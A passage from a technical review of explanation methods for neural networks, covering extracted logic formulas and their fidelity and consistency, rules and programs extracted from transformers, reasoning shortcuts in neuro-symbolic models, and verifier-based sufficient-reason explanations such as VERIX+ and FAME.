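| MNIST | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 100 | 50 |
| CUB | 93.0 | 93.1 | 81.6 | 99.9 | 35.5 | 3.7 |

The entropy layer barely reduced accuracy, and on two of the tasks it beat decision trees by a wide margin. The bird figures are not comparable with those of Koh and colleagues, who used a different set-up. Most of the formulas were also short, whereas Bayesian rule lists, a competing method, needed 146 terms on V-Dem. That method also took about three days to produce its rules for the bird task, compared with three minutes for the entropy network.

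On the hospital data, the formula's prediction differed from the network's for about one patient in five. This contradicts the claim by Ciravegna and colleagues that explanations from a network designed to be interpretable "will perfectly match the classifier predictions". Barbiero and colleagues call the measured fidelity "out-of-distribution", but the test cases seem to be held-out parts of the same datasets. Fidelity on patients from a different hospital could well be lower.

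The formulas themselves deserve a look. For the hospital data, the program extracted

recover ↔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬cancer

and, for the opposite outcome,

not recover ↔ cancer ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal intravenous fluids on day 1).

An old patient with abnormal fluids but none of the three diseases satisfies both formulas, while a younger patient who has had a stroke but has no cancer satisfies neither. The method fits a separate formula to each class without requiring them to be compatible. A doctor who read only one formula would not notice the overlap or the gap.

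In the digit task the concepts were the ten digits, so the formula for "even" lists 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, each with the other nine digits negated. The formula is correct, but the hard part of the task was recognising the digit. In the bird task, the formula for the Western Grebe describes a medium-sized, mainly white bird whose throat is not black and whose under-tail is not white. It does not include the red eyes that the sentence from Hendricks and colleagues gave as the reason.

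### When retraining changes the reason

Consistency measures how often the same concepts appear in the formulas for a class when the network is retrained on a different part of the data. It was 100% for the digits, where there is only one sensible formula, but 29% for the hospital patients and 36% for the birds.

The bird result is striking because fidelity on that task was 99.9%. Each formula described its own network almost perfectly, so the networks must have used different concepts. They could do so because a bird species has dozens of recorded attributes, and many small subsets of these are enough to tell it from the other 199. Decision trees had the same problem, reaching only 21% on the birds and 40% on the hospital data. The measure is also crude because it counts concepts, so it would penalise a switch between two attributes that nearly always occur together.

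Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model out of many equally good ones. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared several sources of this variation and found that the random starting weights had the most influence on both predictions and explanations. Those explanations were importance scores for input features rather than formulas, but formulas read out of a network also depend on its weights.

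Whether it matters that retraining changes an explanation depends on how the explanation is used. An investigator who wants to know why a particular car failed to stop needs the reason for that network's output, even if another network would have had a different one. An engineer looking for errors before release also needs the reasons of the network being tested. But a hospital that retrains its model every month could give a patient a new reason each time while the prediction stayed the same, and the patient could reasonably wonder what to make of it. Barbiero and colleagues also hope that formulas from networks will lead to scientific discoveries, but with a consistency of 29%, a single formula about who recovers from intensive care is weak evidence about medicine.

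One remedy is to look at many models. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which trained sets of equally good models to predict actions in driving scenes, recommends asking what a good model could base its prediction on, and suggests looking for a "consensus explanation". *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) offers a more efficient way to get such a set, by training small separate updates to a shared network. A consensus might be good evidence about birds or patients, but it would be the wrong explanation to give the investigator, because the car ran only one of those networks.

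*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes a different remedy: fixing the list of concepts before training and forcing every model to use it. That probably helps, but it can't be enough alone, because the bird networks all had the same 108 concepts and still had the problem.

### The step that the formula leaves out

The most serious objection to these formulas is that they start from the concept values and don't explain them. The same objection applies to DeepProbLog. A high value for "red light" may come from a traffic light or from an advertisement on the back of a bus. In both image tasks, an ordinary image network produced the concepts without explaining them. *PyTorch, Explain!* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), which presents their software, lists the need for symbolic inputs and outputs as the method's main limitation.

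The objection has little force for hospital records and political indices, because their inputs already have names. But the formulas matched the network least closely on these two tasks.

For images, defenders can reply that people can check the concepts. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a red light, even though they can't see from it whether "stop" came from the right calculation. Koh and colleagues found that the bird models got concepts wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 9% when they tried to read the same concepts out of an ordinary network after training. They add that a model can score well on concepts by relying on accidental correlations if the test images share them.

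*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the parts of the input behind each concept did not correspond to anything meaningful. This is not conclusive, because the methods used to find those parts have weaknesses. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that when the two stages train together, concept values can carry information about the output beyond whether the concept is present. A formula written with the concepts' names would then describe something other than what those names mean.

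Another reply is to explain the concepts with simpler concepts. Ciravegna and colleagues describe chains of networks that do this. The democracy model was one such chain, which computed 82 indices, such as freedom of expression, from 483 more basic indicators, and then computed the verdict from those indices. With images, though, such a chain still has to begin with pixels.

The objection seems right for images, though how much it matters depends on where the network makes its mistakes. When Koh and colleagues corrected the predicted concepts by hand, accuracy rose substantially, so many of the errors came from the step that predicts concepts from the image, which a formula would not explain.

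### Concepts that nobody labelled

Labelling concepts is expensive, and much of the later work tries to avoid it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a method in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, supplies their values. These values may not reflect what is in the picture. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) has a vision-language model list the visual attributes of the training images, combines them into rules, and checks a new image for each attribute in a rule. NeSyViT, covered in the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), replaces the last layer of an image transformer with a layer of on-off units, most of which are inactive. A rule-learning program then writes rules in terms of those units.

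*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) applies the entropy layer to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. An existing tool first marks the part of each graph that mattered most for the output. The paper's system, GLGExplainer, then sorts these fragments into clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. An entropy network learns to reproduce the graph network's outputs from these concepts, and the system extracts a formula from the entropy network. People have to look at the fragments in each cluster to name it.

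In one test, artificial graphs contained a "house", a "grid" and a "wheel" in various combinations. Graphs with exactly two of the shapes belonged to class 1, and all others to class 0. The extracted formula was almost right, but it put graphs with all three shapes in class 1. Azzolin and colleagues checked the graph network and found that it misclassified every one of those graphs too. The formula was right to include this mistake, because its purpose was to explain the network's behaviour rather than to state the true rule.

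The entropy network agreed with the graph network on 96% of the artificial test graphs, but on only 81% of the molecules and 85% of a set of hospital contact networks. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that if the marked fragments are poor, the formula will be too.

### Rules and programs from transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to describe with rules. Their attention layers move information between any two positions in a text, so the effect of a word depends on the rest of the text.

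Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, worked with GPT-2 small, an early language model. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They then looked for rules that predict when a feature in an attention layer becomes active, and found three kinds:

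- Skip-gram rules depend on two words with anything in between. One feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- Absence rules suppress a feature. "Speaks" after a Canadian city promotes "English", but not if the city is Montreal.
- Counting rules depend on how often something occurs, such as the word "games".

The program derives the rules from the weights. For each feature, it shortlists 10,000 pairs of earlier and later features and ranks the pairs by how strongly they should activate that feature. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well, though they worked less well in higher layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all.

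Someone who reads only the examples that activate a feature can easily miss absence rules. One feature seemed to mark the ends of web addresses, but the word "twitter" suppressed it. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the general effect by adding such distracting words to the start of a text. The feature weakened as they added more copies. All these rules describe single components of the model, so even a hundred rules for one feature in one layer fall far short of explaining why the model produced a particular word.

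In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated whole but very small transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They proved that a transformer has an exact translation into their version of the language if one rescaling step in each layer can be replaced by a simpler, linear one. The translation is usually enormous, so their method removes every part whose removal barely changes the outputs, and replaces learned operations with standard ones where it can. They count the result as a success if the program's predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

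For a network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the exact translation had 16,201,616 lines, and the final program had three lines that count the letters and output the one with the highest count. A much smaller network for the same task led to an equivalent program.

The method worked only on networks that generalised to longer inputs than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs with fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs with up to 150. Networks for eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks handled the longer inputs, and only those eight could be turned into short programs. On formal-language recognition tasks, the method worked for nine of the fourteen networks that generalised and none of the three that did not. A network that relies on many special cases may have no short program to extract.

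These programs are arguably more faithful than a formula that only agrees with the network, because they start as an exact copy of its computation and each cut has to pass a test. They also seem to change less when the network is retrained than the bird formulas did. Different random starting weights could lead to different programs, but Huang and colleagues report that the programs were often similar. However, the starting weights affected whether a network generalised, and therefore whether the method could find a program.

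Huang and colleagues doubt that an entire language model could be a simple program, because its training text is so varied. They think it may contain small programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying a string finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Other researchers have found the same mechanism in real language models. No one has yet tested whether the method can extract such programs from a large model.

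## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

The symbol grounding problem is how to connect a symbol in a formula to the thing it is supposed to stand for. Marconato and colleagues introduce it with a case like the following. A dashcam image shows a pedestrian on the crossing and a green light. The car's neuro-symbolic model outputs "stop", and its explanation is the rule red light → stop together with a value of 0.98 for "red light". The output is correct and follows from the rule, but the light is green.

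People usually train these systems on final outputs alone, because labelling concepts is expensive. A programmer names one of the network's values "red light", but the name has no effect on training. Suppose that value becomes high for both red lights and pedestrians, while the value named "pedestrian" stays near zero. The rule requires a stop in both cases, so every output is correct and training does not correct the mismatch. This is called a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still yields correct outputs under the rules.

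The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose a manufacturer puts the same network in an ambulance that follows the earlier rule for emergency vehicles:

stop ↔ pedestrian ∨ (red light ∧ ¬emergency).

With the siren on and a person on the crossing, the network gives "red light" a high value and "pedestrian" a low one, so the rule yields "go". The network could still be perfectly accurate on ordinary footage, so testing it on that footage would not reveal the error. A formal check can miss it too. An engineer might prove that the ambulance stops whenever "pedestrian" is true, but the proof only covers a value inside the network, which can be low even when someone is on the crossing.

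### Never triggering the rule

A network can also satisfy "if A then B" by never reporting A. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it is easy to confuse with a reasoning shortcut. Li and colleagues demonstrated it with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all the sixes in the training data and supplied the rule that if an image looks like a nine when turned upside down, it is a six. A network trained with semantic loss satisfied the rule by learning not to output "nine" for upside-down sixes, and it recognised none of the sixes. Their own method, which tracks how each part of a rule is satisfied, recognised 97.7%.

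That remedy may be fragile. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) repeated the test with 10,000 training examples and five passes through the data. Semantic loss again recognised no sixes, and this time neither did the method of Li and colleagues. The paper's own method, which encodes the rules as a matrix with a separate entry for each logical statement, recognised 92.3%. DeepStochLog, an existing system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. On digits from a different collection, the matrix method reached only 42.4%.

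An ordinary accuracy test reveals vacuous satisfaction, because the network gets the sixes wrong, but it doesn't reveal a reasoning shortcut. The two-way rule (pedestrian ∨ red light) ↔ stop also prevents the car from suppressing both concepts, since the car would then output "go" on images labelled "stop", but it can still confuse pedestrians with red lights.

### Twenty-six wrong maps

We can count how many ways there are to confuse them. Write each situation as a pair (pedestrian, red light), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. A deterministic map assigns one predicted pair to each true pair. With four true pairs and four possible predictions for each, there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. Only some of them keep every output correct:

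| True pair | Correct output | Predicted pairs that yield it |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | stop | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | stop | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | stop | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

This leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is the intended map and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. The ambulance's network has the map that turns all three "stop" pairs into (0, 1).

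Marconato and colleagues give the general count as

Σ (over α in A) 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S] − 1.

Here g is a true combination of concepts, α is a map from true to predicted combinations, and β is the rule that turns a combination into an output. S is the set of combinations that occur in the training data, and A is the set of maps the network can learn. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 excludes the intended map from the count. The formula assumes that the image determines which concepts are present and that each combination has exactly one correct output.

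If M combinations share an output and the network can learn any map, they multiply the number of maps that fit the data by M^M. That factor is 27 for three combinations, 256 for four and 3,125 for five. More footage of the same kind doesn't help, because all 27 maps in the three-combination case would fit even an infinite amount of it equally well.

Renaming each value after training, based on what it responds to, would repair only one of the 26 shortcuts in the dashcam case, the one that exchanges "pedestrian" and "red light" everywhere. The others merge or scramble the pairs, so no new names for the two values would be right.

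### Four causes

The formula has four parts that affect the number of shortcuts: the rule, the training data, the loss (which determines which maps count as a perfect fit), and the family of maps the network can learn. Applied to the dashcam case, it gives these counts:

| Part | Change | Maps that fit | Unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original task | 27 | 26 |
| Rule | Also train on emergencies, using the ambulance rule | 4 | 3 |
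| Data | Leave out all images with both a pedestrian and a red light | 36 | 35 |
| Loss | Label "red light" directly in every image | 4 | 3 |
| Loss | Require a different prediction for each true pair | 6 | 5 |
| Learnable maps | Let each value depend only on its own object | 1 | 0 |

Labelling "red light" also constrains "pedestrian". When the light isn't red, the output is right only if the value of "pedestrian" is correct. When the light is red, the car stops anyway, so "pedestrian" can take either value whether or not a pedestrian is there, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 possible maps. Three of these are unintended, and two of those three miss a pedestrian at a red light. An ambulance using either of those two would still drive on.

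Training on emergencies also leaves three shortcuts, but they are less dangerous. They only affect whether the network reports a red light when a pedestrian is present, and the vehicle has to stop for the pedestrian under both rules. The explanation could still mention a red light that isn't there.

The last change removes every shortcut, but it requires separating the objects first. This is easy when each digit has its own image. DeepProbLog read each digit separately, and Marconato and colleagues note that the full addition task then has no shortcuts, which helps to explain why DeepProbLog could learn digits from their sums. Shortcuts return when the training data contains few sums. If it contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and get both sums right. In street scenes, separating the objects requires hand-drawn boxes or another network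 to find them, and that network makes its own mistakes.

### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

The maps for two concepts can be counted by hand, but the problem is hard in general. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves this for tasks with explicit constraints and as many concepts as network outputs. Deciding whether such a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is quick to check once found, but there is no known short proof, in general, that none exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The proof turns any formula into a learning task whose shortcuts correspond one to one to the formula's solutions.

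Simple checks, such as making sure that no two concepts can be swapped without breaking a constraint, can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample with three outputs that should mean 0, 1 and 2. Each must be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a constraint, but shifting all three to 1, 2 and 0 does not.

Checking a particular task for shortcuts can be practical even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Takemura and colleagues used a logic solver to count the shortcuts in eight tasks from rsbench, a public collection of tests for reasoning shortcuts, stopping at 10,000 per task. Every search took less than a second. MNIST-EvenOdd, where a network has to learn digits from a restricted set of sums, had 35 shortcuts, or one if every digit had to get a different meaning. Both driving tasks reached the limit, but the researchers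 used a few made-up examples for those, and the full training data could rule out some of the shortcuts. rsbench also has its own tool, which estimates the number of shortcuts instead of listing them.

Once someone has found the shortcuts, a few labels may be enough to remove them. In one small addition problem, eight one-to-one mappings fit the constraints, and two well-chosen labels single out the right one. But on one of the driving tasks, a step-by-step repair had to fix the meanings of all 21 concepts, and on the other driving task, no repair succeeded within 100 steps.

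### Interpretable by design?

The case for calling neuro-symbolic models interpretable by design goes roughly like this:

1. The output depends on the input only through the concept values.
2. A stated rule, which a person can read, turns those values into the output.
3. Each value shows whether the thing it is named after is present, and nothing else.
4. So anyone who reads the values and the rule knows why the model gave its output.

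DeepProbLog's design guarantees the first two premises. (Semantic loss guarantees neither.) The third premise fails. All 26 wrong maps are compatible with the first two premises and with perfect outputs, so neither the design nor the accuracy can establish the third.

A concept can be mostly right and still carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that when the light is red, a concept bottleneck model gives "red light" 0.95 if the road ahead is blocked and 0.75 if it is clear. Both values correctly indicate a red light. But if the second stage is a network trained together with the first, it can learn to use the difference, and the output will then depend partly on whether the road is blocked, which no concept represents. Training the second stage on the true concept values prevents it from learning to do this, and rounding the values to 0 or 1 removes the difference.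 Even with rounding, though, a network can use whole concepts for the wrong purpose. A model that also has to learn the rule has even more freedom, because a wrong concept and a wrong rule can cancel out and still give the correct output.

A defender could answer that the third premise can be tested by labeling some images and checking whether the concepts are right, as Koh and colleagues did with their bird models. That seems correct, but the evidence for interpretability then comes from the labels and the test, not from the design, and the test would need repeating for a new city or camera. The frequency of shortcuts in real applications is also hard to estimate. Marconato and colleagues could cite only the many benchmark studies in which shortcuts had occurred. They add that shortcuts do no harm to someone who needs only accurate outputs that obey the rules, as long as the data and rules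 stay the same.

### Remedies and what they cost

Marconato and colleagues survey about ten remedies. The main ones differ in how much human work they need:

| Remedy | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | People to label many images | The network may still misread combinations nobody labelled |
| Add rules or a second task | Expertise, and often new output labels | Both tasks may treat two concepts alike |
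| Prototypes | A few labelled examples | Images of one concept may not resemble each other |
| Rebuild the image from the concepts | An extra network | Concepts can still trade places, and street scenes are hard to rebuild |
| Encourage varied concept predictions | Very little | Concepts can still trade places |
| Process each object separately | A way to isolate the objects | The network may confuse concepts of the same object |

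Some remedies don't apply everywhere. For example, adding constraints to the rule for addition would turn it into a different rule. A second task can help if it is the right one. Given 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, also asking the network which digit is larger still leaves a shortcut. So does asking for the product, because a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 gets the same sum and product. Asking for both the larger digit and the product leaves no shortcuts.

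Prototypes look like the best bargain so far. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, z. The prototype of concept c is the average p_c of these lists over the labelled examples of c. The probability of c for a new image is then

exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / Σ (over every alternative c′) exp(−‖z − p_c′‖²),

so a concept is likely if the image is close to its prototype. The rules still guide training on the unlabelled images, but each adjustment now also depends on which examples an image resembles.

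They labelled one image per concept and measured F1, a score that is high only if the network finds most instances of a concept and rarely reports it wrongly. One test was MNIST-EvenOdd. The other was Kand-Logic, where the concepts are the shapes and colours of simple figures. These are the results for DeepProbLog:

| Training | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 4% | 25% |
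| Pre-training on the labelled images and altered copies | 55% | 91% |
| Prototypes | 96% | 94% |

On Kand-Logic, the labels account for nearly all the improvement, since ordinary pre-training on them does almost as well. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the prototypes make a large difference. Rebuilding the images gave 7%, while encouraging varied predictions and labelling every 4 and 9 in the training data each gave 1%. Combining these last two methods gave 96%, but required far more labels. On Kand-Logic, the score fell to 65% when one concept had no labelled examples and to 42% when two had none.

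The results were different on real driving images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 21 concepts in 126 images from the driving collection that the dashcam example simplifies. Prototypes raised F1 from 8% to 16%, with a spread of about 14 points around both figures, and the network merged far fewer concepts into one another. But with an F1 of 16%, an explanation that names a red light deserves very little trust.

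Removing every shortcut doesn't guarantee that training will find the right concepts, either. Takemura and Inoue trained several systems on the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Any network that gets these right must recognise 0 and 1, which make up about 41% of the test digits, but it can misread the other three. Their matrix method and NeurASP, which also combines networks with logic programs, both classified 41% of the digits correctly, as expected from a shortcut. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the intended reading. NeurASP then rose to 97%, but the matrix method reached only 68% and needed two more sums to get to 99.5%. DeepProbLog scored 0.2% throughout, so its training had failed to satisfy even the original sums, rather than finding a reasoning shortcut.

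### Signalling which concepts are uncertain

If some shortcuts remain, a model can at least indicate which concepts they affect. For an image with a pedestrian and no red light, it could assign a probability of one half each to "pedestrian only" and "red light only". It would still output "stop" with certainty, and its explanation would be that there is a pedestrian or a red light, which is true but less informative than naming one of them.

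Most neuro-symbolic models can't represent this, because they treat the concepts as independent. If "pedestrian" and "red light" each have an independent probability of 0.5, the probability that neither is present is 0.25, and the probability of "stop" drops to 0.75. Training pushes the model away from such answers and towards one confident reading. Marconato and colleagues report that these models tend to assign very high confidence even to badly grounded concepts.

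BEARS, by some of the same researchers, trains several concept networks to produce correct outputs but different concept values, then averages those values. One network may label a pedestrian as a red light while another labels it correctly, so the averages for "pedestrian" and "red light" both fall near 0.5, but "green light" stays close to 0 or 1 if all the networks give it the same value. Five to ten networks are enough in practice. NeSyDM, a more recent method, uses a single model that fills in the concepts step by step, so later values can depend on earlier ones. It matched or beat BEARS in the NeSyDM paper's experiments.

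Neither method removes shortcuts, but both can help people choose which concepts to label. Asking for labels on the most uncertain concepts took fewer labels than the same strategy with an ordinary model, whose confidence is a poor guide to which concepts are wrong. Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence that a concept is right than disagreement is that it is wrong, because the networks may all have learned the same wrong mapping.

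## Proving which inputs were enough for an output

An explanation that uses concepts is limited by how well the concepts match their names. A sufficient reason doesn't need named concepts because it is a set of the network's inputs. If those inputs keep their actual values, the output stays the same however the other inputs vary within a stated range. A program can prove this for every case in the range, whereas a formula extracted from the network may give a different output from the network on some inputs.

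### What guarantees an output and what can change it

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, gave an early formal definition, for classifiers based on probabilities. Let f be the classifier and x the input. A set S of features is a sufficient reason if

f(x′) = f(x) for every allowed input x′ that agrees with x on S.

The set S is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) applied this idea to neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. They called these sets abductive explanations, after abduction, the search for assumptions from which an observation follows.

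Suppose a classifier with three on-off features outputs "yes" when 2a + b + c exceeds 1.5. For the input a = b = c = 1, the total is 4, so the output is "yes". We can test whether some of the features guarantee this output by holding them at 1 and setting the others to 0, which makes the total as low as possible.

| Held at 1 | Lowest total | "Yes" guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | no |
| b | 1 | no |
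| c | 1 | no |
| a | 2 | yes |
| b and c | 2 | yes |
| a and b | 3 | yes, but b is superfluous |
| a and c | 3 | yes, but c is superfluous |

The minimal sufficient reasons are {a} and {b, c}. Only {a} is also minimum, meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer features. Darwiche and Hirth, cited in *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021), proved that every decision over on-off features has at least one minimal sufficient reason. The full set of features is always sufficient, and removing features until no more can be removed without losing sufficiency leaves a minimal reason.

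A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can flip the output when changed while the other features stay fixed. In the example, changing only a, or only b and c, leaves a total of 2, so the output is still "yes". Changing a and b, or a and c, leaves a total of 1, which flips the output. The minimal contrastive explanations are therefore {a, b} and {a, c}.

Minimal sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. A set S is sufficient exactly when no change to the features outside S can flip the output, which means that S shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. The minimal sets that do this are the minimal sufficient reasons. For example, if the contrastive explanations are {a, b} and {a, c}, the minimal sufficient reasons are {a} and {b, c}. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that share at least one feature with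 every minimal sufficient reason.

For the car facing a pedestrian and a red light, the only minimal contrastive explanation contains both, which is why repainting the light alone had no effect.

Shih and colleagues give an example with a classifier for university admissions. It admits a student who has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. There are three minimal reasons for this:

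- work experience and grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

No feature is in all three reasons, so no single change would have led to the student's rejection. Five pairs of changes would have, such as losing both the work experience and the good grades. Another student has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has poor grades. This student's rejection has only one minimal reason, the failed exam and poor grades together.

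### Deleting features one at a time

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient reason is a deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, and check whether any allowed values of the free features change the output.
3. If none do, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Go on to the next feature. After the last one, the fixed features are the explanation.

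One pass over the features is enough because the set of free features only grows, so any feature that had to stay fixed early on would still have to stay fixed at the end.

The result depends on the order in which inputs are freed. In the example, freeing a first works because b and c add up to 2. After that, neither b nor c can be freed, so the result is {b, c}. Freeing b and c first leaves {a}.

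Step 2 requires a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input within a given range changes the output. One method is to calculate the range of every unit. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has three inputs and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the output is class 2. Now fix the second and third inputs and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes 2 × first + 2 × second + third, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the end gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so the second and third inputs are a sufficient reason. (The third turns out to be enough alone.)

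In larger networks the ranges often overlap even when the output can't change, because the calculation overestimates them. Many verifiers then split the problem into two cases, one where a given unit's sum is negative and the unit outputs zero, and one where the unit passes the sum on unchanged. Each case is easier to bound than both together, and the verifier can split it again. The verifier also searches for a counterexample, an allowed input with a different output. Each check ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

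Ignatiev and colleagues translated each network into linear equations and inequalities, with an on-off variable for every hidden unit, and used a commercial solver as the verifier. They tested networks with one small hidden layer on 12 datasets, such as medical records, with 9 to 32 features each. The solver usually found a minimal explanation in under a second. The explanations kept about 60% of the features on average, ranging from 28.5% to 86.7% across the datasets.

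To find a minimum explanation, their algorithm picks the smallest set of features that overlaps with every contrastive explanation found so far, then checks whether that set is sufficient. If not, the counterexample reveals another contrastive explanation and the algorithm tries again. In the example with a, b and c, suppose it tries {b}. Setting a and c to 0 flips the output, so the next set must include a or c. If it tries {c}, setting a and b to 0 flips the output again. The smallest set that overlaps with both contrastive explanations is then {a}, which is sufficient.

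The smaller explanations hardly justified the extra search time. On the nine datasets where both searches finished, they were 0.1 to 2 features shorter on average, and on one dataset each took 2.89 seconds to find instead of 0.06.

### Why pixels cannot go free together

Images have far more features than medical records. Ignatiev and colleagues needed 53 seconds on average to find one minimal explanation for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, even though the networks had at most 20 hidden units and only distinguished between two digits. The search for a minimum explanation never finished within an hour.

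Pixels that can each be freed separately can't always be freed together, so testing them all separately and then freeing every one that passes doesn't work, though it would be much faster. In the example, any one of a, b and c can be freed while the other two stay at 1, but freeing all three allows a total of 0, which changes the output to "no". A program can still identify many necessary features in parallel, because if freeing a feature in addition to those already free produces a counterexample, that feature has to stay fixed whatever else is freed later.

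VERIX+, the leading method before 2026, tests pixels in batches. If a whole batch can't be left free to vary, it halves the batch and tries again. This gives the same result as deletion in the same order, usually with fewer checks, but each check still depends on the outcome of earlier ones.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, adds up how much harm each pixel could do. It takes a linear upper bound on how far a wrong class can get ahead of the right one. The bound has a starting value bᵢ for wrong class i, which is negative if the right class is safely ahead, and a cost cᵢⱼ for each feature j, the most that changing j within its range can raise the bound. A set A of features can go free together if

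bᵢ + Σ (over j in A) cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every wrong class i.

In the example, the total of 4 exceeds the threshold by 2.5, so "no" starts 2.5 behind. Freeing a can narrow that gap by up to 2, and freeing b or c can narrow it by up to 1. Freeing b and c together can narrow it by at most 2, so "no" stays behind and {a} is left as the explanation. Freeing a and b could narrow it by 3, which is more than the gap, so the check doesn't allow it. The check doesn't depend on the order of the inputs and covers the whole batch at once.

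Each wrong class has its own budget, and finding the largest batch of features that fits every budget is NP-hard. FAME instead builds the batch one feature at a time. At each step, it calculates the largest share of any budget that each feature would use, then adds the feature for which that share is smallest. This took roughly a tenth of the time of an exact search and, on each of the four networks tested, left at most about nine more features in the explanation on average.

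For a real network the bound is loose, particularly when many pixels can vary at once. FAME therefore also calculates bounds that assume only a limited number of extra pixels vary, frees a batch no larger than that number, and repeats the calculation. After the last batch, it tests the remaining pixels with the same kind of bound. The pixels it keeps are guaranteed to be sufficient for the real network, because the bound never underestimates how much the freed pixels can change the output. The set may not be minimal, since a loose bound can fail to show that a pixel is safe to free. An optional final run of VERIX+ with an exact verifier removes any superfluous pixels.

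Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits and traffic signs. They used fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters across the image. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time.

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
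|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME alone was faster than VERIX+ on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last. It also gave smaller explanations on three of them. This can happen even though VERIX+'s explanations are supposed to be minimal, because minimal explanations can differ in size, as {a} and {b, c} do.

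On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were larger, with 333 features compared with 313, so the paper's claim that FAME "consistently produces smaller explanations" is too strong. It is also odd that a single round of freeing left only 243 features on this network, since further rounds should only free more.

### Larger networks and unfinished proofs

Bassan and colleagues speed up the checks by merging hidden units that behave similarly, which makes the network smaller. They widen the ranges to cover the error this introduces. If a set of inputs is sufficient for the reduced network, it is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the program tries the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample changes the original network's output too, the set is not sufficient. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged units and checks again.

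Their tiny network shows why splitting helps. With only the third input fixed and all three hidden units merged, the scores range from 4 to 28 for class 1 and from 17 to 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so the check fails. Splitting off one unit narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 for class 1 and 37 to 55 for class 2. They no longer overlap, so the proof succeeds.

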